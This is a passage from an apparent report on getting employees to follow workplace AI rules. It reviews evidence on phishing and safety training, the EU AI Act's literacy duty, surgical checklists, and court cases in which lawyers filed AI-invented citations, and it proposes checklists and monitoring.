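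Training can improve a worker's knowledge, skill, motivation or behavior without improving the others. A clerk may pass a quiz on personal data but never have removed any from a spreadsheet. She may learn how to remove it but see no point in doing so, or intend to do it but run out of time. Knowing the risk doesn't always help either. Many of the employees whom Kirlappos and colleagues surveyed chose an option that they considered a serious breach.

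Training is better suited to errors than to violations, because a clerk who misses a hidden column of names can learn to look for one. It can also reduce violations if it makes complying faster. Suppose practice cuts the time she needs to remove the names from four minutes to one, which a lecture on the importance of privacy would not do. By the seventh sheet, a 20-minute practice session would have saved more time than it took, and she would have less reason to skip the step before a deadline.

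Workers also forget what they learn in training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, cites studies in which people scored better on quizzes just after security training but had lost the gain four or five months later. In one study, the gain was gone after a month. An employer that tests staff at the end of a course is therefore measuring their knowledge when it is highest.

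### Trials of training against fraudulent email

Employers can measure how phishing training changes behaviour by sending staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and recording who clicks. Many use embedded training, which *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes as teaching employees at the moment they make a mistake. An employee who falls for an imitation email goes straight to a page on how to spot the next one.

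Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this method at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight imitation phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. A random half of them saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. The page pointed out the clues they had missed and offered tips, a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional.

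The group with the training page clicked more often than the group without it (3,593 times against 3,087) and took more dangerous actions (2,730 against 2,155). The researchers suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the IT department was protecting them.

Ho and colleagues ran a similar trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, over eight monthly rounds in 2023. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had clicked. In the fifth, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

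On average across the ten emails in the trial, about 14% of the untrained group and about 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy.

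The pages' effect on the people who saw them was larger than 1.7 points, because that figure is an average over everyone in the training groups, including those who had never clicked and so had never seen a page. If a third of them had seen one, and the pages affected nobody else, the reduction in that third would be about 5 points. Embedded training is limited in this way because it teaches only people who have already made a mistake. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

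When people did reach a page, they completed the training in only 24% of visits. Between 37% and 51% of visits ended immediately, depending on the version. Completion was no lower on repeat visits than on first visits, so weariness with the lessons probably doesn't explain the low rate.

Compulsory training didn't help in a third trial, although it should solve that problem. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company between December 2024 and April 2025. About half had to watch videos and take a quiz. Nearly all the others did the same and then practised finding the suspicious features in sample emails. The remaining 462 had no training until the trial ended. Each employee then received one imitation phishing email within three months.

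| Trial | Employees | Training | Clicked without training | Clicked with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | Optional page after a mistake | about 5.2% | about 6.1% |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Optional page after a mistake, in four versions | about 14% | about 12% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Compulsory videos, with or without exercises | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The untrained group in the third trial was too small to show clearly whether training reduced clicks. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with a click rate among trained employees anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to 3.5 points higher, so it doesn't contradict the small benefit at the hospital. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable because each group had about 6,000 people. Those who had done the exercises clicked 10.4% of the time, compared with 10.6% for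 those who had only watched the videos.

The hospital also required every employee to complete a security course with videos and quizzes, and assigned it again a year after they finished. Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked. This part of the study was not randomised, though people's start dates largely determined when their course fell due. The result also doesn't rule out a permanent benefit, which would protect people equally one month and eleven months after the course. But if the benefit were permanent, employees would hardly need to repeat the course every year.

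### Can training make people worse?

Lain and colleagues found a higher click rate among trained employees in a randomised trial, so the result is worth taking seriously. The hospital trial, which had more people and more versions of the page, found a small benefit instead. The safest reading is that an optional page has almost no effect and that a bad one can do harm.

Some of the other evidence that training does harm is weaker than it looks. At the hospital, each additional plain-text lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking again. But only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons, and they probably differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who left theirs unfinished. That difference could also reflect who chooses to finish,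 although finishing a plain-text lesson was not associated with fewer clicks.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of past records from 17 rounds of imitation phishing emails sent to 19,341 staff of an American university between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one round clicked in their next round 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Much of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers estimated that clicking and then receiving the lesson raised the chance of clicking again by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

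Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't show whether the click or the lesson was responsible for the rise. But the lesson's design seemed to matter. The rise almost disappeared after lesson pages that combined an emotional appeal or a rule of thumb with instructions for reporting a suspicious email. It was slightly larger after pages that marked up the clues in the email. Each round had its own email and its own page, so these comparisons depend on only 17 pages, and the emails may explain part of the difference.

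Two other results suggest that a timely reminder may achieve much of what training does. Ho and colleagues report that in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, trained employees did no better than employees who had only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. Lain and colleagues tested warnings shown above the message. People who saw no warning clicked on about 10% of the imitation emails. A short, general warning cut that to under 4%, and a longer one that gave reasons did no better. The warnings appeared on every imitation email those groups received, which real software would not achieve, but the effect is many times larger than any effect of training in these trials.

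### What safety training achieves

*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (2012) covers 22 randomised studies and finds strong evidence that safety training changes what workers do, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries, illnesses or symptoms.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010), an earlier summary of the same research, describes the behaviour: office workers adjusted their chairs and screens, farmers wore protective equipment, and nurses took precautions against infection. Two-thirds of the programmes were a single session, usually of two hours or less.

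Safety researchers disagree about whether hands-on training works better than a lecture. One analysis pooled 95 quasi-experimental studies, which lack full random assignment, covering almost 21,000 workers. The training ranged from lectures, pamphlets and videos to hands-on practice. The more actively workers took part, the more they learned and the more accidents, illnesses and injuries fell. The Institute for Work & Health considered only randomised trials and found just three good enough to compare the methods' effects on behaviour. The differences were consistently small, so it concluded that there was insufficient evidence that one hands-on session works better than one lecture.

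The severity of the hazard may explain some of the disagreement. ISHN's *High risk jobs need highly interactive safety training* reports a later analysis by Michael Burke and colleagues of 24,694 workers in 16 countries, which ranked hazards by severity, from simple falls to fires and explosions. Hands-on training had a clear advantage for the most severe hazards but little for the mild ones. Breaking an AI rule, for example by leaking a salary sheet, frightens people less than an explosion does, so an employer shouldn't count on getting the full advantage from hands-on training in its AI rules.

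### Why the two sets of results differ

Part of the contrast may come from the quality of the research. *Safety Compliance in a Sample of Italian Mechanical Companies* notes that high-quality randomised trials of safety training are generally lacking, and that only seven of the 28 studies in one meta-analysis were randomised. Phishing training once looked just as promising, because laboratory volunteers learned to spot fraudulent emails, in one study after spending 15 minutes on the material. The benefit shrank when researchers ran large trials on people at work, and the effects of safety training might shrink in large trials too.

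The phishing trials also compared people who got extra training with people who already had some. The hospital's "untrained" group still took the annual course, and the company that Lain and colleagues studied was already running an awareness campaign. A farmer who has never been taught about protective equipment has more to learn than these employees did about phishing.

But the biggest difference is probably in what people are trained to do. A nurse who learns to put on gloves before touching blood can see when to do it, and the steps are the same each time, so practice can make the routine automatic. An employee looking for phishing has to notice something wrong in a message designed to look right, among dozens of legitimate ones, while thinking about other work. Practice can't make this automatic, because the next fraudulent email will look different.

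AI usage rules require workers to follow routines and to notice errors. The routines include opening the approved tool, removing names from a sheet and adding a disclosure line. Noticing that a chatbot has invented a delivery date is closer to spotting a fraudulent email, because the wrong date looks exactly like a right one. If that comparison holds, training should improve compliance with tool, data and disclosure rules more than it improves workers' ability to notice wrong answers.

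### AI training at work

Many workers have had no AI training from their employer, including the 41% in the Resume Now survey who reported receiving no AI tools, training or guidance.

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned workers to AI training and then recorded whether they followed their employer's rules. The nearest evidence, from Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' observations of computer science students, suggests that general expertise is not enough.

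When surveys find that trained staff report following the rules more often, the difference may come from who chose to take the training. Suppose that half of a company's 100 employees are careful and follow the data rule 90% of the time, while the other half follow it 60% of the time. The company offers an optional course that has no effect, and 40 of the careful employees and 10 of the others take it. Compliance will be 84% among those who took the course and 66% among the rest, an 18-point gap due entirely to who signed up.

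The bias is reversed if the employer sends people on a course because they broke a rule. The trained group will then look worse than the untrained one even if the course helped.

Comparing the same staff before and after training can't separate the effect of the training from other changes over the same period. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the share of employees who fell for imitation emails dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of a year of continuous training. It was lowest in August, at 2.8%, when about a quarter of the staff were on leave in any given week. A change in the emails alone could also produce a similar fall, since some emails at the hospital fooled more than fifteen times as many people as others. Measuring the training's effect would require a comparison with untrained employees who received the same emails in the same months.

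### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act obliges employers to do something about AI training but leaves them to decide what. It applies to companies that supply AI and to "deployers", which include companies that use AI at work. The original text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces, required them to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

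The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened that duty. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. Employers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and of others who use AI on their behalf, such as contractors. They must take account of these people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the AI and the people it affects. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation's preamble gives two reasons for the change: a strict duty would not suit every organisation, and it added to the burden on smaller companies in particular.

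Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that employers don't need a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. It advises them to record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of their duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

The Act defines AI literacy as skills, knowledge and understanding, and it doesn't require employers to check whether staff follow the rules. An annual slide course could therefore help an employer meet its legal duty even if it changed nobody's behaviour, although giving everyone the same course would be hard to reconcile with the need to consider people's experience and the setting. The employer could use attendance records to show a regulator that it had taken measures, but not to find out whether the payroll clerk now removes the names.

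### What to practise

There is little evidence that an annual slide course changes behaviour. The hospital's yearly course made no detectable difference to clicking, and neither did the compulsory videos at the financial technology company. A course can tell people that a rule exists, which matters when so many use AI without knowing whether they are allowed to, but a short message can do that too. An hour-long course for 1,000 employees takes 1,000 working hours, which the employer could use for something more specific.

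Practising the permitted way of doing a real task is more likely to work. A payroll clerk could bring last month's salary sheet, open the approved tool, remove the names and job titles, get the formula she needs and put the names back. She would leave with a method she could repeat under pressure. This recommendation combines the safety research on routines with the argument that practice cuts the time it takes to follow a rule. Nobody has tested it on AI rules, and adding exercises to the videos in the phishing trial brought no further benefit. However, those exercises had people practise spotting fraud rather than carrying out a procedure.

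Training should also cover what to do instead of breaking the rule. In the university records, the lessons with the best results taught people how to report suspicious emails as well as avoid them. A sales assistant who is told only to keep customer data out of public chatbots still has to write her email, so she needs to know which tool to use and whom to ask if it can't do the job.

When rules require workers to check AI output, an employer should teach a checking procedure rather than general alertness to mistakes. An analyst can practise opening the contract beside the AI summary and ticking off each date, much as hospital teams rehearse with emergency checklists. She can then find a wrong date even if it doesn't look wrong.

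New employees are a sensible group to train first. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, they made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing attempts. They may also have fewer AI habits to unlearn, if they practise the permitted method before colleagues show them another.

A practice session can also test the rule itself. If the analyst has rehearsed the check several times and still can't finish it in the time she has, her manager has to give her more time or change the rule.

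## Checklists and the duty to check AI output

An analyst who has practised checking an AI summary can still forget to do it, or put it off until the summary has gone to the client. A checklist, a short list of steps that people confirm at a set point in their work, can help with both problems. The best evidence on checklists comes from surgery, where researchers have counted deaths and complications before and after teams began using one.

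### How a checklist works

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its surgical safety checklist in 2008. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* describes its 19 items, which the surgical team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Someone reads out an item, such as the patient's name or the site of the operation, and the team confirms it.

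Because the items are written down, nobody has to remember them while thinking about something else. The team also knows exactly when to go through them. A junior nurse can ask a senior surgeon whether the patient has had antibiotics without seeming to doubt him, because asking is part of the procedure. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes the checklist's aims as helping teams recall crucial information and encouraging them to communicate.

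A checklist could remind an analyst to check every date against the contract before she emails the summary, and remind her manager to ask whether she has. Like any reminder, it would not reduce the 15 minutes the check takes.

### Trials in operating theatres

Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before eight hospitals introduced the WHO checklist and 3,955 afterwards (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). The hospitals were in eight cities, which *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel in hospitals* describes as economically varied. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%.

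Complications fell from 11% to 7%. Later papers give this as a fall of 36%, as in *Surgical checklists*, or of about 4%, as in *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*. Both are right, because the first figure is the relative reduction and the second is the difference in percentage points.

The study had no comparison group, and the training and attention that came with the checklist may account for part of the improvement.

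In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths and complications at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted a checklist, and found no significant change in either.

A Norwegian trial had a stronger design than either. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two hospitals adopted the WHO checklist.

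| Study | Operations | Deaths without and with a checklist | Complications without and with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities | 7,688 | 1.5%, 0.8% | 11.0%, 7.0% |
| Norway | 4,475 | 1.6%, 1.0% | 19.9%, 11.5% |
| Ontario | 215,711 | 0.71%, 0.65% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Norway could have been chance, but the fall in complications was too large to be. The Ontario study was big enough to rule out anything like the result in the eight cities, since its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher.

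*Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) tested a different kind of checklist, written for emergencies. Seventeen operating-theatre teams worked through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its crises and relied on memory for the others. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

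Differences in skill between teams can't explain that gap, because the same teams worked with and without the list. The patients were simulated and the teams knew they were being studied, so the gap could be smaller in a real emergency. Still, the trial shows that people in a hurry can benefit from a list if its steps are quick. Teams also use lists in real emergencies. Melekie and Getahun (2015), in *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, found that teams at an Ethiopian hospital used the WHO checklist in only 112 of 282 operations, but 62% of those were emergencies.

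### Boxes ticked for steps nobody did

One explanation for the Ontario result is that many teams filled in the checklist without really using it. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial accompanying the study, although the hospitals had reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations at an American children's hospital. Hospital records showed full compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut, but the observers saw no team complete it. On average, teams carried out 4 of the 13 steps.

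Even the paperwork may be incomplete. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* reports that in gynaecological surgery, 93% of patients' files contained the checklist form, but staff had ticked every item on only 22% of the forms. An employer that only counted forms would have overestimated compliance.

A hospital can also measure compliance from a document other than the checklist. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* draws on observations of 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital, where compliance reports relied on a separate form. In Colorado, hospitals had reported that checklists were standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) found in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* that compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties. Their data came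 from 854 operations recorded by trained staff at ten hospitals.

Van Klei and colleagues, in a study cited in *Comparing compliance*, found that the odds of death were 56% lower when the team had completed the checklist, but no lower when the team had left it incomplete. This is consistent with the idea that half-used checklists achieve little. However, the patient's condition could partly explain the incomplete checklists, because a team whose patient is dying has less time to finish a form.

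Ticked boxes probably aren't the whole explanation. Before the checklist, patients in the eight cities died about twice as often as those in Ontario, so the hospitals in those cities had more room to improve. They had also volunteered, whereas the Ontario hospitals were responding to a government requirement. Three months may be too short for a reluctant team to change its habits. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can prevent harm when a team uses it, but that making it compulsory doesn't guarantee that the team will use it.

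Two details from this research matter for AI rules. *Comparing compliance* cites an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99% of operations but at the end of only 2%, possibly because the team pauses naturally before the first cut, while "before the surgeon leaves" is not a definite event. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* reports that the most common barrier in earlier studies was resistance from individual team members, particularly senior doctors, and a nurse's right to ask does little good if the surgeon won't answer.

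### Why people in a hurry accept AI output

Most checking rules for AI are much vaguer than a surgical checklist. D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First* quotes the policy for court staff in Washington, which makes the user "responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy and dependability of AI-derived work product". A clerk learns from this who will get the blame for a mistake, but not what to compare the output with or when.

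Such a rule also requires people to doubt the AI when a deadline gives them the strongest motive to believe it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting AI suggestions even when they are wrong. It cites research that explains over-reliance as the result of weighing effort against benefit, since accepting a suggestion saves a person the effort of thinking the problem through.

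*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 28 participants made pathology judgements with advice from an AI program. The researchers scored how far each person's answer moved towards the program's. The average score was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

Moving towards the advice is sensible if the advice is good, so this result alone doesn't show that hurried people made more mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images of tissue. AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make these reversals significantly more common, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

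*Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven earlier studies as evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. It treats this link as reliable enough to test a new measure of reliance, assuming that programmers with one hour for a task should score higher than those with four.

Telling people that a task is important may not stop them from accepting wrong AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer to decide when more depended on the decision, but they did not clearly get better at rejecting wrong advice. They deferred to it slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Trust matters more clearly than stakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that people accepted wrong AI advice most often when they rated their trust in the AI at 9 or 10.

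A survey of office work supports this. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used generative AI in their jobs and collected 936. The workers reported thinking critically in about 60% of these examples. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task. Some, including a salesperson with a daily quota, said they had no time to think critically.

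The survey relies on workers' own accounts, and the link with confidence may arise because people rightly trust AI with easy tasks that need little thought. The survey also predates the models of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which gives people a good reason to trust them more and makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch. If checking a citation takes four minutes and one citation in 15 is false, a lawyer finds a false one for every hour of checking. If a better model reduces that to one in 150, she has to check for ten hours to find one, and the work will seem pointless to her long before then.

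### Invented citations in court

The best-documented failures of checking rules are in court filings. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and chatbots sometimes invent a decision or a quotation from one, an error known as a hallucination. These errors are well documented because the opposing side has a strong reason to look up the citations, and the judge's ruling makes the mistake public. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, traces the best-known early example to 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

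The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October, according to Matthew Lee (2026) in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

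Most of these cases don't involve an employer's rules, because the people in them were representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

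The database can't show how often lawyers skip checks. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many contained unnoticed errors. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

The quarterly count now seems to be falling. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases.

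Some of the fall probably reflects the time it takes to find cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 1,390 cases logged for 2026 from the latest total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of them after 2025 ended. The counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow too, though probably not enough to erase the whole decline.

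Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which AI research tools sold to lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in 2024 tests, even though they searched legal databases before answering. Because of their age, those rates are weak evidence about current products. But the problem has not disappeared, since Vaquill describes an April 2026 ruling in which a lawyer admitted using one of these specialist tools.

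### Firms that already had a rule

In several of these cases, the lawyer's firm had a rule that AI output must be checked. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, had such a rule. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court, and nine days later it wrote to the judge to apologise for errors that included AI hallucinations.

In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described its safeguards. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked completion. In the training, the firm told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to "independently check all answers, case citations, and other information" from an AI program. The firm wrote that the people who prepared the motion had not followed its AI policy, and that its general citation review had also missed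 the errors.

The letter does not explain why. Time pressure is a plausible cause, since an emergency motion usually leaves lawyers little time, but the firm did not give it as a reason.

According to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), the firm listed around three dozen errors, some of which were apparently invented passages attributed to real cases. The firm said people were wholly or partly responsible for some of the other errors. A lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed the invented passages.

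Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that Boies Schiller had itself apologized earlier in the year for failing to catch hallucinated content from a lawyer at another firm. People seem to check their opponents' citations more carefully than their own side's.

The rule was just as clear in *Landberg v. City of New York*, which *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys’ Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026) dates to 23 June 2026. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports that the firm's policy required lawyers to review and confirm AI output personally. The lawyer admitted that he broke the policy and negligently failed to verify the AI-assisted part of his research. The court ordered him to pay $8,000 and the firm to pay $2,500.

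Knowing about the danger did not ensure that AI output was checked either. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a firm of roughly 440 lawyers that replaced a rule requiring permission to use AI in briefs with one requiring lawyers to "meticulously review" the output. The lawyer who drafted the filing in question did not review the output that way, although she had published on the dangers of using AI without verification.

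Another New York ruling shows the weakness of a rule that applies only to AI. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, Judge Kevins (2026) considered a filing that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer denied using AI and said she had copied from a brief she found in a legal database. The judge was not convinced, but the lawyer should have opened the cases whether she used AI or copied from a brief. Her supervisor said he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff" and had seen nothing in his own review to suggest she had used it. He also said that any use of AI would have broken the firm's handbook.

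People may not realise that they have AI output to check. The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer who knew she was using AI but wrongly believed that the program checked its own citations. Invented cases then appeared in eight filings.

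Having more lawyers on a case does not guarantee that one of them checks the citations, because each person who signs can assume that someone else has looked up the cases. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that a federal judge fined four lawyers from three firms over a single filing. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, and the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

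These cases show that a clear rule, tracked training and knowledge of the risk can all be in place without anybody opening the cases cited in a filing. They don't prove that checking rules are useless, because firms where the rule worked produced accurate filings and no court rulings, so they are missing from the record. A firm in trouble also has a reason to describe its policy as excellent and the violation as one person's lapse.

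### Thirty citations in 45 minutes

Suppose a lawyer has to file a brief with 30 citations, two of which are false. To check each citation, she must open the case, find the quoted words and read enough to see whether the case supports her argument. If each check takes four minutes, she needs two hours to check them all, but she has only 45 minutes, which is enough for 11.

If she picks the 11 at random, she leaves 19 unchecked. The chance that both false citations are among those 19 is

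19/30 × 18/29 = 39%

so she finds at least one of them 61% of the time. The chance that she finds both is

11/30 × 10/29 = 13%

If she corrects only the false citations she finds, the brief will still reach the court with at least one false citation 87% of the time. Checking more than a third of the citations therefore gives much less protection than it seems to. If she finds one false citation, she should suspect the other 19, and she could ask for more time or delete them.

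She could also check only that the case in each of the 30 citations exists. If each lookup takes one minute, she would have 15 minutes left to complete the full check on five citations, at three more minutes each. Whether that is better depends on what is wrong with the two false citations.

| The two false citations | Eleven full checks find at least one | Eleven full checks find both | Quick look plus five full checks finds at least one | Quick look plus five full checks finds both |
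|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases are invented | 61% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| One is invented, one is real but misquoted | 61% | 13% | 100% | 17% |
| Both are real but misquoted | 61% | 13% | 31% | 2% |

The quick look is excellent at catching invented cases but often misses misquoted ones. It will become less useful if better models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones.

Software can do the quick look for her. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, builds free tools for checking AI's work against real court records, and Charlotin has developed a commercial reference checker. If software confirmed in seconds that all 30 cases existed, the lawyer could do the full check on 15 of them in 45 minutes. Her chance of catching at least one of two misquoted cases would rise from 31% to 76%. She would need to make sure that the software actually ran the check, which the lawyer in Brinsa's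 example did not do.

Two other solutions need no software. Three people could check ten citations each in 40 minutes. Or the lawyer could cut the brief to the 11 citations that matter most and check them all in 44 minutes, which may also improve the brief.

### What a short AI checklist should contain

A useful checklist names the things to open and compare. EDRM's *Chambers Guidance* comes close to this by telling judges' staff never to rely on a language model for a citation without confirming it in one of the main legal databases or in court records. A court rule quoted by UNC Law Library requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", so checking only that they exist is not enough.

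The following list is an illustration for lawyers, and nobody has tested it:

1. Open every cited case in the legal database, wherever the citation came from.
2. Find each quotation on the page you cite.
3. Read enough of the case to see that it supports your sentence.
4. Delete every citation you have not opened.
5. Have a colleague ask, "Which of these have you not opened?"

Item 1 covers citations from a chatbot, a search engine, a colleague or an old brief, so a lawyer can't skip it by mistaking or denying where a citation came from. Item 3 is included because removing a false quotation can leave a false statement in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which lawyers corrected an AI-assisted brief by removing the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

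Item 4 lets a lawyer who runs out of time delete the citations she hasn't checked. Without it, she can only miss the deadline or file them unchecked. However, she may delete a sound authority that would have helped her client.

Item 5 gives a junior colleague the same standing that a surgical checklist gives a nurse. The question calls for a list of citations because "Have you checked everything?" is too easy to answer with a yes. Asking for the list is also a better use of a busy partner's time than a small spot check, since a partner who opens three of the 30 citations at random has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of the two false ones.

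The employer can discourage people from ticking boxes for steps they haven't done by asking for something the step produces. The lawyer could put a link to the case and the page number beside each citation in the draft. Adding them takes seconds if she has the case open, and her colleague can click on any link to check it. She could still have a chatbot supply the links and page numbers, though.

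Other jobs need different items but the same kind of wording. An analyst's list might require her to compare every date, amount and name in the summary with the contract, mark each one in the contract, and delete from the summary anything she can't find there. A list for routine internal notes would probably do more harm than good, since people stop reading what they see dozens of times a day. An employer should reserve checklists for work that goes to a court, a client or the public, or that would be hard to correct later.

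The timing of the checklist matters as much as its wording. If the whole list appears when the lawyer clicks "file" with ten minutes left, she can only delete most of her citations or tick the boxes without checking. She should do the first three items as she adds each citation to the draft, when she is already thinking about the point it supports. She should do the last two at a fixed step before filing, such as when she sends the draft to the colleague who will ask the question.

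A lawyer who leaves checking citations until the end has to stop writing early enough to check them all. At four minutes each, 30 citations take one person two hours, so if the brief is due at five o'clock, the draft has to be finished by three.

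## Monitoring and penalties

A firm that tells its lawyers when and how to check citations also has to find out whether they do it and decide what happens to those who don't. Monitoring can raise compliance a great deal. But in the longest study of it, the gain shrank after about two years, and compliance fell below its starting level in the hospital units that stopped monitoring.

### How monitoring and penalties are meant to work

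Deterrence theory comes from criminology and assumes that people weigh what they gain by breaking a rule against the penalty they expect. According to *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a penalty should deter people more if it is certain, severe and swift. The decision rule for compliance already contains the first two, as p × S. It helps to split p into two parts:

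expected penalty = d × e × S

- d is the chance, as the worker sees it, that the employer detects the violation.
- e is the chance that the employer then punishes it.
- S is how bad the penalty would be for her.

Suppose a payroll clerk thinks her employer notices one in 50 cases of staff pasting salary data into a chatbot, and punishes half of those with a warning that she would pay £1,000 to avoid. Her expected penalty is £10. If new software raises the chance of detection to one in five, the expected penalty becomes £100. To get the same increase from punishment alone, the employer would have to make the warning ten times as unpleasant.

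Monitoring deters workers only through their own estimate of the chance of being caught, so software that nobody knows about may collect evidence but can't deter anyone. *The impact of awareness of being monitored on computer usage policy compliance* (Raddatz, Marett and Trinkle, 2020) concludes from a survey that penalties may work only to the extent that employers can detect violations.

Monitoring can also help without any penalty, by giving workers feedback. For example, a clerk could learn from a message on Friday that three of her ten sheets still contained names, a mistake she might otherwise never notice.

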